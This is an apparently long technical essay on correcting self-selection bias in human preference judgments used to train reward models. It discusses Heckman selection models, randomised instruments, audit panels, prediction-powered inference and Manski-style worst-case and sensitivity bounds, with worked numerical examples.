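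If one response is better, this kind of selection exaggerates its lead, as in the earlier threshold example. Tying the correlation to length doesn't fix this. If the longer response is better in half of all pairs, selection favours the longer response in those pairs and the shorter one in the rest. The estimated correlation is then about zero again, and the lead remains exaggerated.

Rao and Kupper's threshold model, which treats each logged skip as a tie, suits this case better. But it assumes that people skip because the responses seem equally good, and some people may not have noticed the question.

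A model of thumbs ratings can give likes and dislikes different probabilities of being recorded. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) does this for each topic, since the people who rate answers are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied. In its simulations, one kind of feedback was up to 30 times as likely to be recorded as the other. The method's estimate of the system's true quality was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, while the simple average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43. This accuracy required prior information about how often satisfied users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up, and real platforms rarely know either.

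### Why the model needs an instrument

For one kind of comparison, a log of displayed pairs gives two numbers, how many people answered and how their answers split, but the model has three unknowns, $d$, $m$ and $\rho$. If half the people answer and favor the first response two to one, the data fit equally well with a true share preferring the first response of 50% and a correlation of 0.5, 67% and no correlation, or 78% and a correlation of $-0.5$.

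Economists often avoid this problem by assuming a simple form for the outcome equation. If wages are linear in $x$ and $\lambda$ is curved, they can use the curvature to estimate how much of the pattern is due to selection. This is a weak basis for a correction because, as Mai and Wu (2023) point out in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, $\lambda$ is nearly linear over a wide range. The regression then can't separate the effect of $\lambda$ from those of the other variables. Two of the studies in Bushway and colleagues' review found correlations of 0.9 or more between the correction term and crime severity, and could estimate their models only by dropping severity.

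*The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) surveys simulation studies of the method and strongly recommends first checking for collinearity between the correction term and the other regressors. If collinearity is a problem, an ordinary regression on the selected data is the most robust of the simple estimators, even though it ignores selection.

A neural reward model can't rely on the curvature of $\lambda$ to separate preference from selection, since the network can learn nearly any function of the text, including $\lambda$ itself. Separating the two requires some other source of information.

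An instrument is a variable that affects whether people answer but not what they say. Suppose a platform randomly offers some people a bonus for judging the flattering and plain responses, which raises the share who answer from 50% to 90%. If people are really evenly split and the correlation is 0.5, flattery's share of the judgments falls from 67% to 54%. If 67% of people really prefer flattery and there is no selection, the share stays at 67%. The bonus gives the platform a second response rate and a second split but adds only one unknown, the readiness to answer with a bonus, so the platform now has four numbers and four unknowns.

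In the version of the same experiment with selection, only 38% of the people who answer because of the bonus prefer flattery. The model extrapolates this trend to the 10% who still don't answer and estimates an even split overall.

Valid instruments are hard to find after the data have been collected, and only four of the 25 criminology articles had one that might be valid. Mai and Wu use an algorithm to select which variables to leave out of the outcome equation, based on how well the model fits the recorded outcomes and whether the estimated correlation is plausible. That may improve predictions, but a good fit can't prove that a variable has no effect on the outcome.

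Even with an instrument, $\rho$ can be very uncertain. An example in Stata's manual uses 95 households and treats private schooling as recorded only for those that voted for a higher property tax. Income is the instrument, appearing only in the selection equation. The estimated correlation is $-0.70$, with a 95% confidence interval from $-0.999$ to 0.96. The selection rule was invented for illustration, but the wide interval shows that a small set of yes-or-no outcomes can reveal little about unobserved causes.

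### An experiment with neural networks

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the correction on neural networks using data with known true answers. Each data set had 2,000 points along a curve, with random noise added to the outcome. The chance that an outcome was observed fell from about 95% at one end of the curve to 5% at the other, and also depended on an instrument and on a hidden variable correlated with the noise. About half the outcomes were observed.

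Howe trained groups of five networks and checked how often their 90% prediction intervals contained new outcomes in the region where the chance of observation was 30% or less. These are the results when the hidden correlation was 0.9:

| Method | With an instrument | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Two-step correction | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Both equations fitted together | 89.1% | 84.7% |

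Inverse propensity weighting, even with the exact propensities, covered only 43.1% of outcomes when the instrument was present, which is worse than no correction. The average prediction was off by 0.68, compared with 0.44 without weights and 0.002 for the two-step method. The weighted networks' error was therefore larger than the standard deviation of the noise, which was 0.5. Weighting did harm because it gave the largest weights to points that were observed despite a low propensity, and those points tended to have extreme noise. Weighted preference data could have the same problem if the few people who answer despite a low propensity do so because they have unusually strong opinions.

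Without an instrument, the joint fit's average prediction was still off by 0.58, and it estimated the correlation at 0.14 instead of 0.9. Its intervals contained the truth 84.7% of the time because its five networks disagreed so much that the intervals became very wide, and wide intervals contain the truth more often wherever they are centred.

The joint fit also let the network absorb the selection effect into its predictions unless Howe held the correlation at zero for the first 100 rounds of training. In one trial without this step, the estimated correlation ended up near 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. A reward model is far more flexible than these networks, so it would probably need a similar precaution.

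Howe also hid half of the outcomes in two real data sets, on California house prices and wine quality. Apart from networks trained on the full data, the two-step method gave the best-calibrated intervals in regions with few observations. But Howe had chosen a selection rule with a valid instrument and a linear effect of the hidden variable, the conditions the method is designed for.

Results were much worse on data with naturally occurring selection and no instrument. Researchers choose which benchmarks to report for a new machine-learning model, and Howe fitted Heckman's model to tables of these published scores. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached 1 or $-1$, a well-known sign that the data can't determine it.

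All of these experiments used numerical outcomes rather than comparisons. A number carries more information about the hidden noise than a choice between two responses does, so a correction for comparisons should be less precise with the same amount of data.

### Search results that nobody saw

The closest application to ranking is in web search. A search engine shows only its top results, so users can't click on a relevant page further down. Weighting the observed clicks can't make up for the missing ones, just as it can't make up for comparisons that a platform never assigns.

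*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) adapts Heckman's two steps to this problem. The first step predicts whether the engine showed a page, using both shown and unshown pages. The second predicts clicks from the page's features and the inverse Mills ratio, then ranks pages by predicted clicks.

They tested the method on search data from Yahoo in which experts had graded every page. A simple ranker trained on 1% of the data produced the results lists, and the researchers simulated clicks on the relevant pages down to a cutoff. They set the chance of a click on a relevant page in position $i$ proportional to $1/i^{\eta}$. With $\eta=1$, a relevant page in third place gets a third as many clicks as it would in first place, and with $\eta=1.5$ it gets about a fifth.

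On the smaller of two data sets, the Heckman method ranked relevant pages better than propensity weighting when $\eta$ was 0 or 0.5. At $\eta = 1$ the result depended on the measure, and at $\eta = 1.5$ weighting did better. When a tenth of the clicks went to irrelevant pages, the Heckman method was also clearly better at $\eta = 1$. On the larger data set, it did better than weighting at every level tested.

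These results are encouraging for search but provide little evidence about self-selection. The simulated engine chose pages using only their recorded features, so the missing clicks were missing at random given those features. Heckman's method is designed for hidden causes, but the simulation had none that linked what the engine showed to what users wanted. The inverse Mills ratio may have helped as an extra feature that summarised how likely the first ranker was to show a page, especially as Ovaisi and colleagues kept the $\lambda$ term in their final predictions.

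They also used no instrument and fitted a linear equation to clicks, which are yes-or-no outcomes. Both choices matter less for ranking pages than they would for estimating how many people prefer a response.

### Finding an instrument for annotation

No one seems to have published a Heckman-type model of people's comparisons of AI responses. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) includes explicit models of missing data in a research agenda for preference learning. A platform trying a Heckman-type model would have an advantage over most economists because it can randomise its own instrument. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, recommends this for opinion polls, since it is much easier to defend the assumption that a variable has no direct effect on people's answers if the variable is randomised.

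Pay is the most obvious candidate. A random bonus can change response rates greatly, but it might also change verdicts, since well-paid annotators may read more carefully or hurry through more comparisons to earn more. The bonus also has to increase willingness to answer by a similar amount among people who prefer either response. A small bonus might attract mainly people with low incomes. If they also have different tastes, as in the example of students who need Pell Grants, the model will account for the change in verdicts incorrectly.

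Users of a free chatbot might respond to a different reward. A site like Chatbot Arena could randomly vary whether it promises to reveal the models' names. Voters see the names only after choosing, so the names can't influence the vote, though impatient people might click at random to see them.

Randomised invitations work only if the platform varies how strongly it invites people. If it asks some users and not others, the second group gives no judgments to compare with the first group's, and the people who answer in the first group are as self-selected as before. A platform could instead show everyone the question and randomly vary the size of the button or the number of reminders. A larger button seems unlikely to change which response someone prefers. A reminder is riskier, because the person may have forgotten one of the responses by the time it arrives.

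A comparison's position in an annotator's queue also affects whether it gets a judgment, since people stop before the end. Shuffling the queue makes the position random, but tired annotators may judge differently, for instance by picking the longer or more confident response without checking it. Queue position would then affect the verdict directly, even in a shuffled queue.

Time of day is weaker still, because people who use a chatbot at night may differ from daytime users and write different prompts, and the same person may want a different kind of answer at work than at home. A platform could randomise when it asks for feedback, but that would solve only the first problem.

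Howe also suggests using the annotator or the batch as an instrument. Using the annotator suits measurements with one correct value, but annotators' tastes differ in preference data, so the verdict depends on who judges the comparison. Batches are more promising if the platform assigns comparisons and people to them at random and keeps the instructions the same across batches.

To check an instrument such as a bonus, a platform needs a panel whose members answer every comparison. It can't just compare the verdicts of volunteers with and without the bonus, because selection alone would make them differ. If the platform randomly varies the panel members' pay and nobody drops out, any difference in verdicts must come from the pay itself. The same design works for button size and queue position. Such a test needs roughly 10,000 judgments at each level of pay to have an 80% chance of detecting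 a direct effect of 2 percentage points. Even then, volunteers might react to pay differently from panel members.

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested randomised incentives in a survey about work by linking it to administrative records that covered everyone, including people who hadn't taken part. Participants and nonparticipants differed greatly, even after adjustment for recorded characteristics, and the incentives correctly revealed that the survey was biased. Existing methods for correcting the bias gave ranges that were too wide to be useful or answers far from the truth.

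Their own model came closer by allowing two hidden influences on whether people take part, instead of the one in Heckman's selection equation. Chatbot feedback may need the same refinement, because some users never notice the rating buttons while others notice but ignore them. Only the second group's decision not to rate is likely to depend on what they thought of the response.

Low response rates also make the population's true preferences hard to estimate. Suppose people are evenly split between flattery and plainness, the correlation is 0.5, and a bonus doubles the response rate from 1% to 2%. Flattery's share of the submitted judgments falls only from 93.5% to 91.5%. The model has to infer the true share of 50% from that two-point drop, and if the bonus also affects judgments directly, an effect of the same size could produce the drop or hide it. About 90% of the people who answer only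 because of the bonus prefer flattery. 98% of the population never answers, even with the bonus, and the model's estimate of their preferences comes from the assumption of a normal distribution.

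## Collecting random judgments to measure and remove the bias

A platform that can randomise a bonus can also randomise who judges what, and then it needs far fewer assumptions about the people who don't volunteer judgments. In a random audit sample, the platform assigns comparisons at random and nearly everyone answers, as with LaunchCast's random songs. A few hundred to a few thousand of these judgments can be enough, because the platform only needs them to measure the volunteers' bias. The volunteers' judgments can still supply most of the training data.

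### Running an audit

Suppose the target is the share of a chatbot platform's users who would prefer each response, across all the comparisons the platform displays. The platform randomly draws comparisons from its log and annotators from its users, then pairs them at random. It also shuffles the order of the comparisons and of the responses within each one. Eckman (2025) recommends paying annotators adequately, writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level and testing them before collection starts.

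Annotators who skip a comparison should be able to choose a reason from a short menu. "No preference" is an answer, which the platform can record as a tie. "I don't know the subject" and "I don't want to read this" leave the judgment missing, for different reasons. *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) also suggests keeping process data such as the time spent on each screen, which can help identify people who click without reading.

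The audit should cover both the comparisons that volunteers judged and the ones they skipped. Suppose 80% of people prefer the flattering response in half of all comparisons, 20% prefer it in the other half, and people who prefer it are 1.65 times as likely to submit a verdict as people who don't. Volunteers then favour flattery 62% of the time, while a random panel that judges every comparison favours it 50% of the time. A panel that judges only the comparisons volunteers answered favours it 54% of the time, because volunteers answer more often where flattery is popular. An audit limited to those comparisons would therefore estimate the selection ratio at 1.38 instead of 1.65.

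Volunteers usually judge answers to their own prompts, while panel members judge answers to other people's. The platform could separate the effect of authorship from that of self-selection by also asking a random sample of users to judge every comparison in their own chats for a week. If the platform shows private chats to strangers only when the users who wrote them consent, some self-selection comes back.

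### Turning the difference into a correction

The odds among submitted judgments equal the true odds times the selection ratio. An audit estimates the true odds, so dividing gives the ratio:

$$\text{selection ratio}=\frac{\text{volunteers' odds of preferring } y_1}{\text{audit panel's odds of preferring } y_1}.$$

Suppose 6,200 of 10,000 volunteers prefer the flattering response, compared with 400 of 800 panel members. The estimated odds ratio is 1.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 1.9. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the panel.

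To estimate ratios for several features at once, an analyst can fit one model to both sets of judgments. Let $V=1$ for a volunteered judgment and 0 for an audit judgment, and let $f_j$ measure feature $j$, such as length or flattery. The log-odds of preferring $y_1$ are

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)+V\sum_j k_j\big[f_j(y_1)-f_j(y_2)\big].$$

Each $e^{k_j}$ is the selection ratio for one feature, with the others held fixed. If flattering responses also tend to be long, fitting the features together avoids attributing an effect of flattery to length. The platform then drops the $k_j$ terms and uses $r$ as the reward. Volunteers' judgments still help determine $r$ for everything else, such as whether people prefer one way of explaining a bug to another.

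This correction can only remove selection on features that someone thought to include. It also treats every difference between volunteers and the panel as the result of selection, although volunteers may have read less carefully. Carelessness shrinks all reward gaps, so multiplying the volunteers' gaps by an extra factor can account for much of it.

### How many judgments an audit needs

Suppose the volunteers are so numerous that their share for the flattering response, $p_V$, is known almost exactly. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the true share is $p$ instead, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an audit needs about

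$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_V(1-p_V)}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p_V-p}\right)^2$$

judgments. The table applies this formula to cases where people are really evenly split. Its last column gives the number of random judgments that would estimate the true share with the same mean squared error as an unlimited supply of volunteers.

| Volunteers' share | Error in the reward gap | Judgments needed to detect the bias | Random judgments with the same mean squared error |
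|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 2,200 | 278 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 | 100 |
| 62% | 0.49 | 130 | 17 |

The last column comes from comparing two squared errors. If the true share is one half, an estimate from $n$ random judgments has an average squared error of $0.25/n$. With unlimited volunteers, only the squared bias remains, which is $0.05^2=0.0025$ for a bias of five points. An estimate from 100 random judgments has the same average squared error, since $0.25/100=0.0025$.

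Even the smallest bias in the table can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a reward model that learns a recurring error, a shift from 50% to 53% across a class of prompts. With a training penalty of $\tau=0.1$, the resulting error in the reward gap multiplies the odds of the favoured response by 3.3.

The sample sizes assume independent judgments, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If 39 annotators give 20 judgments each and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.05, the 780 judgments are only as informative as 400 independent ones. Recruiting more people for fewer judgments each avoids most of this loss. The required sample size also applies to each feature separately. If only a fifth of comparisons set a flattering response against a plain one, a simple random draw needs 3,900 comparisons to include 780 of them. The platform can instead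 draw those comparisons more often and give them less weight when it estimates overall averages.

At the three to five minutes that the Berkeley students spent on each Arena battle, 780 judgments take 39 to 65 hours of work.

### Why more volunteers don't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact identity for the error of an average from any sample, random or not:

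$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma.$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether it gets recorded, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The identity is another form of the earlier formula, in which the bias was a covariance divided by the average propensity.

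In the evenly split comparison, 16.5% of people who prefer flattery submit a judgment, as do 10% of the others. If a million people see the comparison, the platform receives 132,500 judgments. The correlation between preferring flattery and submitting a judgment is only 0.096, but the estimated share who prefer flattery is off by 12 percentage points. An estimate from 17 random judgments would have the same mean squared error. If both response rates were a tenth as high, the correlation would fall to 0.028 and the error would stay the same, so a small correlation doesn't by itself show that the error is small.

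Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a correlation of about $-0.005$ between responding and voting for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random answers. Nobody can estimate the correlation from the selected sample alone, because it contains no one who stayed silent. Meng could estimate it once the votes had been counted. Preferences have no equivalent of an election result, so estimating the correlation for them requires an audit.

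Official vaccination records allowed a similar check in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared them with three surveys of American adults. A survey on Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, but in April its estimate was only about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. By May it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people run by Axios and Ipsos was off by 4.2 points in mid-May, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

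The Census survey was badly wrong even though its weights matched the population on age, sex, race and education. The Axios–Ipsos panel needed only light weighting. Ipsos recruited its members by drawing postal addresses at random and lent tablets to people without internet access. A platform that wants an audit panel should therefore focus on recruitment before it relies on weights.

A smaller, designed sample can still be inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox* compared two surveys of vaccination in India. The international version of the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by an average of 37 percentage points, and a designed survey one-ninth its size overestimated it by 14.

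In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the US Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They built it to track trends and compare places. By early May, its ranking of states had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking. Even in late March, when the two rankings agreed poorly, a random national sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match it.

Reward models also rank, so this defence could apply to them if the bias were about the same for every response. A survey that overestimates vaccination by about the same amount in every state still puts the states in the right order. A reward bonus for flattery raises the scores of only some responses, which can change their order. The volunteers' rankings are therefore most trustworthy among responses that are equally flattering, equally long and alike in whatever else affects who answers.

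### Combining a small random sample with a large selected one

We can estimate verdict-specific propensities from the audit, but not from a log of answers alone. In the flattery example, 8.25% of displayed comparisons receive a verdict for flattery. If the audit shows that half of people prefer flattery, the propensity of that verdict is $0.0825/0.5=0.165$. Schnabel and colleagues estimated their weights for songs in the same way.

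A model trained on volunteers can also make the audit more precise. Let $q_i$ be its predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first response in comparison $i$. Prediction-powered inference averages the predictions over all $N$ comparisons, then adds the average error found in the $n$ audited ones:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{audit}}(L_i-q_i).$$

If the model predicts 62% for flattery and the panel gives 50%, the second term is $-12$ points and cancels the bias. This is the doubly robust method with propensities that the platform sets itself, so poor predictions make the estimate noisier without biasing it. Good predictions reduce the number of judgments needed. If they explain 30% of the variance in verdicts, 780 judgments give about the same precision as 1,100 without them. The method requires a random labelled subset, as *AI-Generated Measurements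 for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* points out, so volunteers' judgments can't replace the audit's in the second term.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) corrected survey answers after language models had simulated them. As few as 100 human responses, about 1% of a full survey, reduced the bias in the estimates to 5% or less. The study also warns against using all the human responses for fine-tuning, which leaves none for measuring the remaining error.

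Simply pooling the two samples helps much less. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, trained models on 311,704 ratings of songs that listeners chose and 2,700 ratings of random songs, then tested how often the models ranked a liked song above a disliked one. Matrix factorization scored 0.727 when trained on the chosen songs alone and 0.730 when trained on both sets. It scored below 0.6 when trained on only the random songs, which most of the 15,400 listeners had not rated.

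The paper's own method learns balancing weights for the chosen ratings, adjusting them until the model's weighted error on those ratings matches its average error on the random ones, while keeping the weights as even as possible. This raised the simple model's score to 0.739. Added to an earlier method that already used the random ratings, it raised the score from 0.741 to 0.749. On the coat data, with 6,960 chosen and 232 random ratings, the corresponding gain was from 0.766 to 0.772.

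These gains are small. For comparisons, the method can't remove selection that depends on the verdict, because its weights depend on the user and the item but not on the rating itself.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn weights that can depend on the verdict, and test them on reward models. They train a model on weighted judgments, measure its loss on a small target set, and calculate how that loss would change if each training judgment had slightly more or less weight. They then adjust the weights and repeat. In one version, the weight depends on the prompt, the winning response and the losing response, so judgments where the flattering response won can get less weight than judgments where it lost.

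The training data were 155,577 votes from Arena. For science, mathematics and coding, the target set had 6,796 comparisons and the test set another 6,796. Weighting the votes reduced the loss on the test set by 15%, to 0.578. The unweighted loss was therefore about 0.68, close to the 0.693 a model would get by always predicting 50–50. The best method that selected votes instead of weighting them had a loss of 0.619.

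This gain doesn't measure how much self-selection the weights removed. Qualified annotators or automatic checkers labelled the target set, so it differed from the votes in subject and standards as well as in who had volunteered. The other target set, 3,000 votes on expert prompts, was itself a curated part of Arena's data. An audit sample could serve as the target set without changing the method, but nobody seems to have reported that experiment.

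A simpler option, which Driss and colleagues include as a baseline, is to train the reward model on the volunteers' judgments and then fine-tune it on the audit. This doesn't require a model of who answers. However, a large reward model can memorise the audit's 780 judgments, including their noise, and may learn little about kinds of comparison the audit barely covers.

If a platform can afford only a small audit, a good use of it is to choose between finished models, since volunteers' held-out judgments can favour the wrong one. Suppose two reward models disagree on 20% of comparisons, and the better one is right in 60% of those cases. About 970 audit judgments would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test needs judgments that the platform hasn't used for training or tuning.

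The volunteers' data is still useful. In *BPL* (2025), a recommender trained on ratings of items that users chose made large errors on random items they would seldom rate, but consistently small errors on many of the items they were likely to rate. Meng's analysis implies that a small random sample should get far more weight than its size suggests. For example, an estimate from 100 random judgments should get the same weight as one from unlimited volunteers with a five-point bias, and the average of the two has half the mean squared error of either alone.

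### Matching annotators to the population

A panel may still contain too few people from some groups. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted the survey method of weighting by population shares. They copied the under-represented groups' annotations until the proportions matched the population's, rather than attaching weights.

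They tested the method on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators. Half of the population was more likely to call a tweet offensive, but the skewed pool had six lenient annotators and three strict ones for each tweet. The method duplicated every strict annotation. A language model trained on the adjusted data predicted the population's split of opinion about as well as one trained on a representative pool. The errors of a model trained without the adjustment grew as the two groups disagreed more.

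The F1 score, which measures yes-or-no accuracy, hardly differed between the training sets. Developers often judge reward models by accuracy, but a model can pick the right winner and still overstate the reward gap.

Few annotators reported hate speech, and for this label the method helped only on tweets that divided them. The simulation also favoured the method, because group membership caused every difference in opinion and the researchers knew everyone's group. Real platforms need to find out which traits affect both participation and judgments, collect data on them from annotators, and obtain reliable population figures for the same traits.

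### Refusals, empty answers and expertise

People randomly assigned to annotate can refuse. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter doubt that random recruitment will work well for annotation, because many people have no interest in labelling data for AI models. If only 5% of the people invited to an audit responded, the sample would still be mostly self-selected.

People decide whether to join a panel before they see any comparisons, so their verdict on a particular pair of responses can't affect that decision. Their traits can, but weights can correct for the traits the platform records. Skipping a comparison after reading it is more likely to cause bias, though a high response rate limits the effect. If 95% of panel members who prefer flattery answer and 85% of the others do, an even split looks like 53–47, compared with 62–38 among the volunteers in the earlier example.

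Pressing everyone to answer, however, will lead some people to give opinions they don't hold. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such answers can make selection appear in an audit when there is none. Suppose 60% of people prefer a response and volunteers report this accurately, but 30% of the panel answers at random. Then 57% of the panel will favor the response, and the selection ratio will appear to be 1.13 instead of 1.

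Panel members should therefore be able to say that they have no preference or don't know. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option changed the results dramatically. In a labelling experiment that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe, fewer than 3% of annotators chose that option and the distribution of labels stayed the same, so offering it seems to do little harm.

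Random annotators may also be unable to tell whether a medical answer is correct. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers disagree about whether annotators should be random, representative or specially qualified, and often don't explain their choice. A platform can combine random selection with expertise by drawing at random from a population of doctors. It can also ask doctors which answers are correct, then ask a random sample of users which of the correct answers they find more useful. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter also discuss training annotators to judge alike as a remedy, but this would erase the differences in taste that an audit of preferences is meant to measure.

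An audit also becomes outdated, because a new version of the language model writes different responses, and training on the reward pushes it towards responses that were rare when the panel made its judgments. The volunteers can change too, as in the Facebook survey, whose error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 points by mid-May. The selection ratio for a feature such as flattery may stay accurate for longer than the judgments used to estimate it, since it describes when people answer and not how good a particular response is, but only new audit judgments can confirm this. A platform that collects 100 audit judgments a week on its current model's responses has 800 after eight weeks, enough to detect a steady five-point bias.

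## Bounds when the selection process is unknown

Some teams, such as outside researchers working with a published preference data set, can't run an audit because they can't go back to the people who skipped a comparison. They can still work out which conclusions hold whatever those people would have chosen, and how strong the selection would have to be to overturn the rest.

### The worst case

Suppose 30% of people answer a comparison and 70% of them prefer response A. Then 21% of the population is on record for A and 9% for B. If all the silent people prefer B, A's true share is 21%. If they all prefer A, it is 91%. The economist Charles Manski set out this argument in 1989. It splits the population into people who answer and people who don't:

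$$P(L=1)=P(L=1\mid S=1)\,P(S=1)+P(L=1\mid S=0)\,P(S=0).$$

The data determine everything on the right-hand side except $P(L=1\mid S=0)$, the silent people's preference, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The resulting interval is as wide as the share of people who stay silent, here 70 percentage points. Showing the comparison to more people doesn't narrow the interval unless a larger fraction of them answer.

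The reward gap between A and B could be anywhere from $-1.32$ to $2.31$. These bounds can determine which response ranks higher only if more than half of the whole population has recorded a preference for the same response, which is impossible when fewer than half of people answer. At the response rates of ordinary chat products, the bounds rule out almost no possible values of the gap.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) applied the bounds to an election poll in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. The New York Times and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters in the summer of 2024 and got 1,532 responses. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the 98.6% who didn't respond, the result becomes 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points. Weighting respondents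 by age or education doesn't narrow this range, because the nonrespondents in each group could still prefer either candidate.

Assumptions about the people who did not respond narrow the range. If between 30% and 70% of them preferred Trump, the margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If their support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower than the respondents', the estimate is 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*.

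Knowing how common a hidden trait is may still leave wide bounds on how many users would like an item. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders*, give an example equivalent to this one. Half of all users have the trait, but only a fifth of those who saw the item do. Of those who saw it, 60% liked it, but the data don't show how the likes split between people with and without the trait. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the share of all users who would like the item could be anywhere from 33% to 78%. Their inputs imply a narrower range, 37.5% to 75%, but that still leaves open whether most users would like it.

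### Limiting the selection ratio

The worst case is usually far-fetched, since it requires every silent person to prefer the same response. Sensitivity analysis replaces it with a limit. Suppose people who prefer one response are at most $G$ times as likely to answer as people who prefer the other. Because the observed odds are the true odds times the selection ratio, the true odds must lie within a factor of $G$ of the observed ones. In the example, the observed odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33:

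| Limit $G$ | Possible share preferring A |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection on the verdict) | 70% |
| 1.5 | 61% to 78% |
| 2 | 54% to 82% |
| 2.33 | 50% to 84% |
| 3 | 44% to 88% |

A stays ahead until $G$ exceeds 2.33, which is the breakdown value for the claim that most people prefer A.

The response rate also limits the ratio, because nobody can answer with a probability above 1. If 30% answer, people who prefer A can be at most 8.8 times as likely to answer as the others. At that ratio, A's share equals Manski's lower bound of 21%. If only 1% answered, the ratio could be as high as 331.

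The volunteered judgments can't be used to determine $G$. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a similar limit, on how far hidden causes can shift the odds of receiving a treatment, and notes that policymakers choose it from their prior beliefs. It also suggests calibrating the limit against credible bounds obtained another way. For preference data, an audit of a similar product could supply those bounds. The audit imagined earlier put the selection ratio for flattery between 1.4 and 1.9. With $G=1.9$, at least 55% of people would prefer A, so A would still rank higher.

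### Reporting a breakdown value

With a limit of $G$, selection can shift a reward model's gap between two directly compared responses by at most $\log G$. A learned gap of $d$ therefore keeps its sign until $G$ reaches $e^{|d|}$. This threshold is 1.11 for a gap of 0.1, 1.65 for a gap of 0.5 and 7.4 for a gap of 2.

A developer could report the share of test comparisons that keep their order at $G=1.5$, 2 and 3. Separate figures would help for comparisons in which selection is most likely, such as a flattering response against a plain one, since an overall figure could hide them among thousands of easy cases.

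Errors add up when two responses are linked only through a third. If annotators compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C, each comparison can be off by up to $\log G$, so the estimated gap between A and C can be off by up to $2\log G$. Selection could then account for an entire gap of 1 once $G$ reaches about 1.65, compared with 2.7 if annotators had compared A and C directly.

The formula also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. When annotators disagree so much that the model no longer fits, refitting is safer than using the formula. If the concern is flattery, the developer can take every judgment in which a flattering response beat a plain one, divide its weight by $G$, and retrain, repeating this with larger values of $G$ until the ranking in question flips.

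Breakdown values are estimates, so they need confidence intervals. If 210 of 300 volunteers prefer A, the breakdown value is 2.33 with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 3.0, and the lower end is the safer number to quote.

Readers also need something to compare the number with. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) leaves out recorded variables one at a time to measure how much each matters, then compares the results with how much a hidden cause would have to matter to overturn the conclusion. The comparison was close in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017), where the estimated breakdown point was 0.041 and the reference values were 0.040 for household size and 0.063 for age. Given sampling error, the true breakdown point could have been below both.

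Suppose that ignoring annotators' ages changes the odds on a comparison in preference data by a factor of 1.2. To overturn a result with a breakdown value of 2.33, a hidden cause would have to be more than four times as strong as age on the log scale. This is only mildly reassuring, because whether people answer may depend far more on their verdicts than on any recorded trait.

### Training for the worst case

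A developer can also build the limit into training. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, let recorded features $X$ affect selection as much as they like but limit how much the outcome $Y$ can add:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{P(S=1\mid X,Y)}{P(S=1\mid X)}\le\Gamma.$$

Their $\Gamma$ compares each group's response rate with the average, whereas $G$ compares the two groups' rates with each other. In the flattery example, the groups answer at rates of 16.5% and 10%, which average 13.25%. The selection ratio is 1.65, but a $\Gamma$ of 1.33 is enough to allow for this difference.

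Training then minimizes the loss on the population, among those the limit allows, where the model does worst. For numerical outcomes, finding that population means multiplying the weight of the largest losses by $\Gamma$ and dividing the weight of the others by $\Gamma$. Because the weights must average 1, only the worst $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of cases can gain weight, or a third of all cases when $\Gamma=2$.

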